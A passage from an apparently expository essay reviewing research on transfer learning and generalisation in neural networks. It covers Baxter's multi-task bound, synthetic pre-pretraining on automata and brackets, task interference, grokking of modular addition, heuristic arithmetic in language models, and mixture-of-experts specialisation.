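*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) proves a bound of the same form. When n tasks are learned together, each needs at most a constant times a + b/n examples, where a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right description, and b measures how wide a range of descriptions the learner has to choose from. Baxter also proves a lower limit of the same form for one type of network, so the formula is not just the result of a loose proof.

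To see what the formula implies, take the invented values a = 50 and b = 10,000, and set the constant to 1.

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Total with sharing | Total if learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,050 | 10,050 | 10,050 |
| 10 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 100,500 |
| 100 | 150 | 15,000 | 1,005,000 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 | 10,050,000 |

Learning the first task takes almost as many examples as learning the first ten together. With 100 tasks, each needs 67 times fewer examples than it would alone. Once the shared part has been learned, a new task needs only about 50 examples, because only its output part remains to be learned.

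The saving is this large only when most of the difficulty is in the shared part. If we swap the two values, so that a = 10,000 and b = 50, learning 100 tasks together reduces the examples needed per task by less than half a percent. Baxter shows that the gain from learning n tasks together can range from none to a factor of n. The theorem is therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute over modules, since separate modules would waste a great deal of data when b is much larger than a, but almost none when a is much larger than b.

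Baxter tested the idea on the 385 strings of ten 0s and 1s that contain between one and four 1s. In every task the right answer depended only on the number of 1s, which allows 14 different tasks, not counting the two that always have the same answer. A network that learned a single task from 131 examples got that task completely right, but its shared part did not reflect the number of 1s. With five tasks and only 31 examples of each, the shared part separated strings with different numbers of 1s fairly well. With 13 tasks it separated them perfectly.

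### Which new tasks the theory covers

Baxter's theory offers two guarantees, which require very different numbers of tasks. The bound of a + b/n applies to the tasks the network trains on. General intelligence also depends on handling new tasks, and guaranteeing that the shared part will suit those requires a number of training tasks roughly proportional to b, or about 10,000 with the invented values. The 100 tasks in the table would need few examples each, but the theorem would not yet guarantee anything about a 101st.

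Baxter calls this requirement very large and expects real learners to need far fewer tasks, because the proof allows for the worst case. His experiment supports this, but it was small. He picked the 13 tasks at random from the 14, with repeats allowed, so the network met about nine different tasks on average, which left few new ones. In a more demanding test, described in the later paper, he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters, then kept it fixed while learning to recognise 2,600 others.

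Both guarantees assume that the tasks come from one environment. In Baxter's model, an environment is a set of possible tasks with a probability for each, and new tasks are drawn from it in the same way as old ones. In one of his examples the tasks are to recognise different people's faces, and in another they are to diagnose different diseases from the same laboratory tests. The bound on error rests on the same assumption about examples within a task, that new ones are drawn in the same way as old ones.

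The theory doesn't explain how to tell whether two domains belong to one environment. A puzzle game such as BP35 might belong with other puzzle games, with everything that involves solid objects, or with neither. A general learner faces domains that nobody listed in advance, so nobody could have assigned them probabilities. Baxter's result shows how few examples a learner needs in a new domain if it resembles the old ones. The third premise is that real domains do resemble each other, and it needs evidence.

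Even within one environment, training on many tasks can fail to teach a network what a new task needs. Suppose a network could learn to extract colour, size and shape from photographs of fruit, but all of its 100 training tasks depend only on colour. A thousand more such tasks would teach it nothing about shape, so it would be no better prepared to tell apples from pears. Similarly, when Baxter's network was trained on a single task, the function it learned gave the same answer for strings with two, three and four 1s, and its shared part did not distinguish between those strings.

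Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, make this condition explicit. They write C(H) for the complexity of the possible shared descriptions and C(F) for the complexity of the part that belongs to each task. If the training tasks are diverse enough, the total number of examples needed to learn the description across t tasks scales as C(H) + tC(F). The number per task therefore scales as C(F) + C(H)/t, which is Baxter's formula in different notation. After that, the number of examples needed for a further task scales only with C(F). The result holds even though the learner is never shown the correct description and must infer it from the answers.

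Tasks that are too similar all depend on the same features, which suggests a reason to train on very different domains. But the theorem still assumes that one description works for every task. Experiments would have to test whether any description works for both a cellular automaton and a chess game.

### From cellular automata to chess

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules soon produce a uniform row, some produce repeating patterns, some produce patterns that look random, and a few produce complex structures that are neither regular nor random.

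In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) used these automata for an early test of transfer between distant domains. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, each to predict the behaviour of a single rule. They then froze the inner layers of each network and trained only the input and output layers on three new tasks: continuing a sequence of coloured shapes, continuing a harder sequence in which the shapes also turned and moved, and predicting the next move in chess games between strong players.

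Networks trained on more complex automata generally did better. An automaton's complexity correlated with how quickly a network later reached 80% accuracy on the easy shapes (0.73) and the hard ones (0.39), and with its final accuracy in chess (0.44). Networks trained on some of the most chaotic rules did worse on the hard shapes and on chess, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best training data are complex but still partly predictable.

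Zhang and colleagues shuffled the successive states of an automaton, which preserved each state's spatial pattern but removed the rule linking one state to the next. Networks trained on the shuffled data learned the easy shapes much more slowly, and some never reached 80%. The benefit therefore came at least partly from learning how the states change over time.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity", which goes far beyond their evidence. A correlation of 0.44 means that a straight-line relationship with complexity accounts for only about 19% of the variation in chess accuracy. The correlation also compares one automaton with another, so it doesn't measure how much training on any of them helps with chess. The input and output layers were trained on human games, so some of the chess knowledge came from those games. The study is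 best read as an early sign that training on one domain can help with a very different one.

### Abstract data before text

Later studies let the whole network keep learning. Researchers train it briefly on abstract data, then on text as usual, and compare it with a network that skipped the first stage. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a more varied kind of automaton, a grid of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible values each. Each sequence follows a new rule, given by a small neural network with random weights, so the language model cannot memorise the rules and has to work out each one from the states it has already seen.

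Lee and colleagues trained models first on 164 million tokens of this data (a token is the unit in which a model reads its input) and then on web text, code or mathematics. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of tokens of nested brackets or ordinary text in the first stage. The table shows each model's final perplexity on data it had not seen. A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 14 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

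| First stage | Web text | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 1.92 | 8.11 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 1.84 | 7.70 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 1.85 | 7.91 |
| General web text | 14.69 | 1.89 | 8.14 |
| Educational web text | 14.66 | 1.89 | 8.16 |

The automata reduced perplexity by 4% to 6% in all three domains, and did better than a first stage with about ten times as many tokens of text. The effect on reasoning tests was less consistent. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a set of varied language tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score with one attempt fell slightly. A programming test showed no statistically significant gain.

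The best kind of abstract training data depends on what a model will learn next. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks on the output of simple algorithms, then on tasks that each needed one skill. Training first on balanced brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a list of 30 pairs from 10% to 98%, while an elementary automaton was the best preparation for adding numbers written backwards. Larger models trained on a small amount of such data needed only 55% of the normal amount of web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach their usual performance. Lee and colleagues also found that moderately complex automata helped most with code, and more complex ones with web text.

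These experiments were small by current standards, so the benefit might have disappeared in larger models with more text. In September 2026, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Their main first stage used interleaved brackets, where each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one but the pairs may cross. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, they compared results across three sizes and four mixtures of text, code and mathematics.

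The average score on ten language tests rose by 0.8 points for the smallest models, 1.4 for the middle size and 1.3 for the largest. In a longer run, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the same model trained without brackets reached 62.0 after 84 billion. The first stage took about 1% of the computing. At 7 billion parameters the average gain was 0.6 points, but that model was trained on much less text for its size. Most of these figures come from single runs, and one of the four mixtures did not benefit at two of the three sizes, for reasons Yamaguchi and colleagues could not identify.

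They also changed what the models learned afterwards. Raising the share of mathematics in one mixture from 1.3% to 17% barely changed the gain, which went from 1.9 points to 2.0. Removing web text, so that only code and mathematics remained, reduced the gain to 0.2 points. The ten tests were mostly about language and everyday reasoning, so this result does not show that brackets fail to help with code. Lee and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues measured performance on code itself and found clear gains.

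These gains are real, and a saving of a quarter of the text is useful to anyone paying for the training, but they are much smaller than the 67-fold reduction in the best case of Baxter's theory. In Baxter's terms, most of what a language model has to learn seems to lie outside what language has in common with an automaton or a set of brackets.

### From one kind of reasoning to another

Language models also learn by reinforcement. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Mathematics is popular for this training because answers are easy to check. Its use raises the question of whether a model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at anything else.

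*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 openly available models that had done well on recent mathematics tests. The models were also tested on science questions, programming, planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. Some had improved in these other domains as well as in mathematics, but others had not, so a gain in mathematics is not enough to predict a gain elsewhere. The models also differ in their original training, their data and how their developers improved them, so comparing them cannot show which of these factors made the difference.

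*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) introduces Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. The effect of reinforcement learning depended heavily on the domain. In mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text models first train on, it could draw out knowledge a model already had. In domains rarer in that text, it was more likely to build new ability. This suggests that models need more domain-specific practice to improve at logic, simulation and tables than at science or code.

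Two models trained on all six Guru domains, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, did better across 17 tests than any other open model trained by reinforcement on open data. A single network can therefore learn all six domains without serious interference. But the comparison does not show that the domains helped each other, because the two models were trained on far more varied problems than most of their rivals, and that alone could explain the result.

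If reinforcement mainly draws out existing knowledge, some gains that look like transfer may have another source. Suppose a model read thousands of physics textbooks during its initial training, then practised mathematics and improved at physics. It might have learned a pattern common to both subjects, or it might have learned to write out and check its working, which let it use the physics it already knew. That habit is a useful general skill, but it would help much less in a domain the model had never read about.

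### Ruling out simpler causes

Experiments with abstract data separate these possibilities better. Brackets and automata contain no facts about physics and no English words, so overlap between the first stage and the later tests cannot explain the gains. Extra training is also unlikely to explain them, because when Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the brackets with the same number of training steps on held-out text, the average change was between −0.2 and 0.4 points, depending on model size.

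Output format might matter if both stages used the same symbols. Lee and colleagues ruled this out by resetting the layers that turn tokens into internal codes and back before training on text, so only the layers in between carried over. Both stages still required the model to predict the next item in a sequence.

The first stage might instead help only by leaving the weights at a convenient size. Training can be slow or unstable when weights start too large or too small, and any first stage might correct this without teaching the network anything. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, most of the benefit disappeared. Lee and colleagues gave a smaller model random weights with the same basic statistics as the trained ones. This lowered perplexity from 17.83 to 17.77, whereas the trained weights lowered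 it to 16.32, so the statistics accounted for about 4% of the gain.

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative control in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. They trained some small language models to follow a stack, where the last item added is the first to leave, and others to follow a queue, where the first item added is the first to leave. If someone adds A, adds B, removes one item and adds C, the stack holds A and C, while the queue holds B and C. Both sets of models saw the same lists of steps and differed only in the answers they had to give.

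After training on text, the two sets of models were about equally good at predicting it. But training on the stack task first improved answers to questions that need several facts, by up to 3.9 points out of 100 on one test, while training on the queue task first made them worse than having no first stage. The stack task helped consistently only with questions where one step depends on the last, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and not with comparisons, such as which of two films is older. Format, vocabulary and length of training cannot explain the difference between the two tasks' effects, so the cause must lie in what each task required the model to compute.

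The useful computation is harder to identify. A queue always holds the most recent additions in their original order, so a model only has to count the removals and copy the end of the list. In a stack, each removal cancels a particular earlier addition, so the model has to match each removal to its addition, as it would match brackets. This may be why the stack was better preparation for following a chain of facts, but Shinnick and colleagues did not examine how the models' weights changed, so the explanation is a guess.

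Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful skill models learn from brackets is finding a particular earlier item. Earlier researchers had supposed that brackets teach nested structure, which then helps with grammar. Across 12 comparisons, the models became better at recalling a list of nouns from earlier in the text in all 12, reliably so in seven, but the benefit for grammar was reliable in only one. Automata, which have no nesting but also require finding an earlier item, helped almost as much as brackets.

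Lee and colleagues found a possible mechanism for this skill. Some parts of a language model, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", these heads make "Curie" a likely continuation. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many of these heads as models with random weights. In language, code and automata alike, what followed something before will probably follow it again. This pattern is shared across very different domains, although it is much simpler than the inverse-square law.

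The evidence does not yet favour one account over the others. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared only four kinds of synthetic data, too few to establish that retrieval is what matters. Researchers also disagree about where in the network the useful knowledge lies. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which pass information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Lee and colleagues found that attention layers carried most of the benefit for web text, and that also keeping the trained feed-forward layers reduced it. Jiang and colleagues found that feed-forward layers were more useful for natural language and attention layers more useful for pure code. The results may differ because the two groups used different abstract data.

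Shinnick and colleagues found that stack training helped most before training on text, less in the middle of it, and not at all afterwards. On an artificial test of following four links in a chain, models trained on the stack data last did worse than models never trained on it. Stack training seems to change what the network learns from later text, and so to act more like an inductive bias than a finished skill, which should also have been useful when added at the end. Baxter's formula depends only on the number of tasks and examples, so it does not capture this effect of order.

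### When one task harms another

Sharing parts of a network between tasks can also do harm, because the tasks may need the same part to do different things. Networks learn by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error (the gradient) and adjusts the weight to reduce the error. If two tasks share a weight, their gradients may point in opposite directions, so that a change that reduces the error on one task increases it on the other.

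Suppose a shared weight w starts at 0, the error on task A is (w − 1)² and the error on task B is (w + 3)². The error on A is lowest at w = 1, and the error on B is lowest at w = −3. At w = 0 the gradients are −2 for A and 6 for B, so their sum is 4, and a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to −0.4. The error on B falls from 9 to 6.76, while the error on A rises from 1 to 1.96. If training continues, w settles at −1, where both tasks have an error of 4, although training on either task alone could have reduced its error to 0.

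Giving each task a small part of its own can remove the conflict. For example, if w stays at −1 while A adds 2 to it and B subtracts 2, both errors fall to 0. Baxter's output parts work similarly. Such parts are enough when they can make up for the differences between tasks. When tasks need different values for most of the shared part, they have to share less of it, but sharing is also what reduces the number of examples needed.

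Yamaguchi and colleagues measured a large case of negative transfer. One of their first stages trained the model to remove repeats from a list of symbols, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. In models with 3 billion parameters, this reduced the average score on the ten language tests from 49.4 to 42.2. Scores fell with all four mixtures of training text, and the largest drop, 11.2 points, was in predicting the last word of a passage. The first stage lasted only 500 steps, but scores had not recovered after thousands of further steps on text.

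The models in this experiment learned the tasks one after the other, so the gradients never competed within a single step, unlike in the example of A and B. Instead, the weights learned on the first task conflicted with those needed for text. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that training on removing repeats didn't help because a model can do that task by keeping a record of the symbols it has seen, without finding any particular one again. That would explain why the models gained nothing, but not why they lost seven points.

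Jiang and colleagues found that the same kind of task improved the prediction of both text and code. Their models were smaller, trained on less text and tested differently, and it is not clear which of these differences matters. The disagreement suggests that the same pair of domains may be helpful or harmful, depending on the network and how it is trained.

After a network learns one task, some of its layers can help with a new task while others interfere. In a small experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a network to copy its input, then tested it on finding an item in a list. Accuracy was 80 percentage points higher when they kept only the attention layers and reset the rest than when they kept everything. The attention layers had learned something very useful from copying, but the other layers had kept the network from using it. Jiang and colleagues found which layers to keep by testing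 several combinations on the new task. A general learner in an unforeseen domain would also have to find out what to keep, and each trial would use up some of the examples that transfer is supposed to save.

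## Whether trained networks learn general rules or many separate heuristics

A network trained on many domains could learn a few general rules that apply across them, or it could learn many heuristics that are each useful for only some inputs. Both can produce the same answers, so researchers have to look inside the network or give it tasks where the two would give different answers. Simple tasks give the clearest results, because researchers already know the rule they are looking for.

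### A rule for adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does modular addition, which is addition on a clock face (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 = 7, because the count starts again after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

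The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It turns a number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. To add a and b, it uses the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

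One value of k is not enough to distinguish the correct answer clearly from wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4.

Several measurements support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer closely follow a single frequency. The strongest evidence that the network computes with these frequencies comes from altering it. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five from the output, the error rose significantly, but when they deleted everything except those five, the error fell by 70%. When they removed all five from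 the signal that the neurons pass to the output, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

The rule replaced the memorised answers gradually. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes, and over the next 8,000 the rotation mechanism formed while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. Accuracy on those sums then jumped as the network lost what it had memorised. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, which favoured the rotation mechanism because it needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never got past memorising.

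Networks do not always learn the same mechanism, even for this simple task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings makes networks learn different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how particular frequencies emerge from random starting weights. The rule is also narrow. It works for every pair of numbers on this clock, but a clock with 100 hours needs different angles, which the network would have to learn.

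### Arithmetic in language models

Language models have seen far more kinds of data than this network, but their arithmetic looks less like a rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models that are now old, mainly the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any working. To find which parts of a model affected its answer, they copied internal activity from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed. The parts they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough.

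Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active in subtractions when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. For 226 − 68, many small increases add up to make 158 the highest-scoring number, though no single neuron identifies it as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these.

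They then switched off one type of heuristic at a time. If the heuristics produce the answers, accuracy should fall more on prompts that fit that type's pattern than on other prompts, and on average it did. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by about 29 percentage points from an average of 95%. The drop was not larger partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. Switching off several heuristics that matched a particular prompt lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia, another of the four models, removing 25 neurons per layer that implement such heuristics brought accuracy close to zero.

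The model's mistakes also fit this account. More heuristics were relevant to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support. Unlike the network that learned modular addition, Pythia never replaced one method with another. It already relied mainly on heuristics at the earliest stage of training when it did arithmetic well, and they developed gradually from there.

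The study has important limits. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%. Llama 3 also reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it could not easily use the column method children learn, which depends on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. A model that writes out its working can also follow the column method, adding only single digits at each step. That procedure would be general even if the model used heuristics to add the digits.

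### Orbits without gravity

Arithmetic is a small part of what a language model learns, which might explain why it never finds the rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer only on planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws, and the network learned to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999).

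To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner given only a few examples has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions, so its answers reveal them. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the output depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's theory, and trained the network a little further on each. If the network already represented orbits by these quantities, it should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. But it often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

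They also trained the network to predict the force of gravity, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's F ∝ m₁m₂/r². One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits the distance between the bodies. A comparison learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time. The network had learned regularities that were good enough for predicting positions but of little use for predicting forces.

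Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. They tested whether it gave the same answer when two lists of moves led to the same board, and different answers when they led to different boards. The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on these measures, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network better at tracking the board. The networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which makes sense because the training task only required them to predict legal moves.

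The network may have failed on orbits largely because of how it received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues point out in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, its internal codes formed only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86. A network with a poor map cannot accurately calculate distances or the gravitational forces that depend on them.

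Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary coordinates, adding noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions a network could use. They then tested how well linear formulas could recover two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force of gravity | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
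|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network is given the last 100 positions, it seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did. It calculates the force when given only the last two, which are enough to determine the next position under Newton's theory.

Both methods are compact rules, but the force law applies more widely. The ellipse describes orbits, whereas the force law has the same form as the laws for electric charge and sound. But the network that used ellipses made more accurate predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the rule that is less useful in other domains.

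This experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can learn something close to Newton's law, so the failure that Vafa and colleagues found is not inevitable. However, the researchers already knew the law and could choose a setting to suit it, which nobody could do in an unforeseen domain. They also showed only that the force can be read from the network's activity, not that the network would use it when learning a new task.

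### Skills that depend on other skills

If networks mostly learn separate skills, it should be possible to train a network on one skill alone, or to extract that skill from a larger network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested both and found obstacles to each.

The experiment used a task based on parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd or even. The network receives 64 random bits, along with a signal for which ones to count. Each of four simple tasks requires the parity of four particular bits, and a harder task requires the parity of all 16. Parity is difficult to learn because a learner that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four.

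Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the harder one within 2 billion examples, even though only a fifth of those examples came from it. None of the 40 networks trained on the harder task alone learned it within the same number of examples. This is probably because a network trained on all five can first learn the four simple parities and then combine them, instead of searching for all 16 bits at once.

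This is one reason a specialist might need general training, but it applies only when the skills build on one another. The parity task is artificial, and Michaud and colleagues do not know how common such strong effects are in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from large amounts of text. Broad training is most useful when nobody knows in advance which simpler skills matter, because a designer who knew could teach only those.

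Isolating one skill from a trained network is also difficult, because its parts are often spread across the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one family. A little further training often restored some ability on the other family too. How entangled the two were varied a lot between networks trained on the same tasks. Training only on the wanted family while pushing whole groups of weights towards zero separated the two much better.

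They tried to reduce a language model to its ability to predict Python code. After some further training on Python, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python. This suggests the model had no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that their fairly simple method could find. Even so, shrinking the general model took less data than training a small Python model from scratch. They did not check how much other knowledge the shrunken model kept, so it may have been less specialised than it looked.

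These results suggest that specialised modules are feasible but may still depend on general learning. An engineer can build a good specialist, such as a cheap Python assistant, by starting with a general model. Because this method requires a general model, it is less helpful to someone who hopes specialists will make general models unnecessary.

### What experts specialise in

A mixture-of-experts language model could in principle develop modules without anyone designing them. Many of its layers contain small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If separate experts came to handle biology, law and programming, this would suggest that dividing knowledge by domain is efficient.

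Researchers have disagreed about whether the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise by subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) recounts that the developers of Mixtral, an early open model of this type, found little difference in which experts were used for different subjects and concluded that syntax mattered more than topic. Other researchers have found experts that respond mainly to one field. *What Gets Activated* (2026) identifies such experts in three models and changes how much weight the router gives them. Accuracy in mathematics was between 1.2 and 5.5 percentage points higher with the weights turned up than with them turned down. These experts matter, but the models could still do most of the mathematics when the experts had less influence.

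Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in narrower jobs than whole subjects. They had a language model describe each of several hundred experts in one sentence, based on the passages where the expert had most effect. A second model then used each description to pick out that expert's passages from a mixed set, usually accurately. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another completes chemical names that end in "-amine" or "-ase", and a third deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

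Herbst and colleagues tested some of their descriptions of what experts do on new sentences. For example, an expert that completes idioms should be active at "the" in "address the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. On sentences written for them, the experts usually ranked among the main contributors to the expected word. The router did not select an expert in 80% of cases when the sentence was written for a different one. Herbst and colleagues also sorted the model's vocabulary into groups, and found that experts in the later layers looked much more specialised with 5,000 narrow groups than with ten broad ones.

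*RouterInterp* considers the possibility that an expert covers many very small, unrelated domains. This would be hard to detect by sorting text by subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that different domains rely on partly different neurons, even within experts that serve several domains. In the open model OLMoE, the overlap in neurons between domains was about 24%, rising to 48% when only tokens found in all the domains were compared. Shared vocabulary therefore explains some of the overlap, but the same word can still involve different neurons in a legal text and a medical one.

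The experts in these models do not look much like modules for separate domains. A single sentence passes through many experts, and some of them perform functions that are useful in almost any subject, such as joining parts of words. But this is not strong evidence that domain modules would work badly. Developers usually train routers to spread tokens fairly evenly, so that a few experts do not process nearly all of them, and this may discourage specialisation by subject.

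### Whether different models converge

If separately trained models arrived at the same internal description of the world, this would suggest there is a common structure for learners to find. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are converging in this way. They report that larger vision and language models are more alike in which items they treat as similar.

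In one common test, a vision model processes photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each captioned photograph, researchers list the ten nearest neighbours according to each model and count how many appear on both lists. If seven appear on both lists for a picture of a tabby cat, the score for that picture is 0.7.

The result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large models can get high similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), agreement about which items are near neighbours still grew with model size after the correction, but the growth in overall similarity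 largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend because it is applied to the best match among many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement about neighbours also weakens in larger collections of images. In a small collection, the ten items nearest to a picture of a spaniel may be the other dogs. In a very large one, they may all be spaniels, so the models have to agree about much finer details. The paper finds that vision and language models agree well about broad categories but less well about the order of items within a category. It also finds that recent language models no longer align better with vision models as they get better at reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend does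 continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both papers find that a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind do.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters using CKA, a measure of overall similarity. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Networks with similar designs evidently process inputs in similar ways even when their weights are random. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, so similar representations did not lead to good reasoning.

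Many researchers still think the convergence is real. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that simple linear transformations can match representations learned from text, images, sound and brain activity, and that this doesn't require anything like Plato's ideal reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), however, suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation, and recommends studying how models use their representations in particular tasks.

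There is good evidence that different models often agree about which things are broadly alike. However, a photograph of a cat and its caption are two views of one thing, so agreement between them does not establish the kind of shared structure the third premise requires, such as structure common to chess and protein folding. Two models could also agree that spaniels are like terriers while one uses a general rule and the other uses hundreds of heuristics.

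### How far heuristics can go

A network that contains heuristics may still generalise well. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, though they doubt that any single heuristic could cover all of arithmetic. But a set of heuristics can cover much more than any one of them.

Suppose a network has to add two whole numbers whose total is at most 1,000. There are 501,501 such sums. The network could store the remainders of each number from 0 to 1,000 after division by 7, 11 and 13, which takes 3,003 entries. It would also need three tables for adding remainders, with 49 + 121 + 169 = 339 entries in total. To add 226 and 68, it looks up the remainders of 226 (2, 6 and 5) and of 68 (5, 2 and 3), and the tables give 0, 8 and 8 for the sum. The only number up to 1,000 with those remainders is 294, the correct total.

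Together, the remainders always identify a single answer, though each alone leaves dozens possible. A network with these 3,342 entries would get every sum right, including hundreds of thousands it had never seen. Goldblum and colleagues' error bound supports the same conclusion, because it is the same for one long rule as for many short heuristics of equal total length.

The difference appears when the problems change. For 600 + 500, the network would answer 99, because 99 and 1,100 have the same three remainders. It would also have trouble deciding which of two numbers is larger, since remainders are a poor guide to size. Column addition works for numbers of any size, and its digits also make numbers easy to compare.

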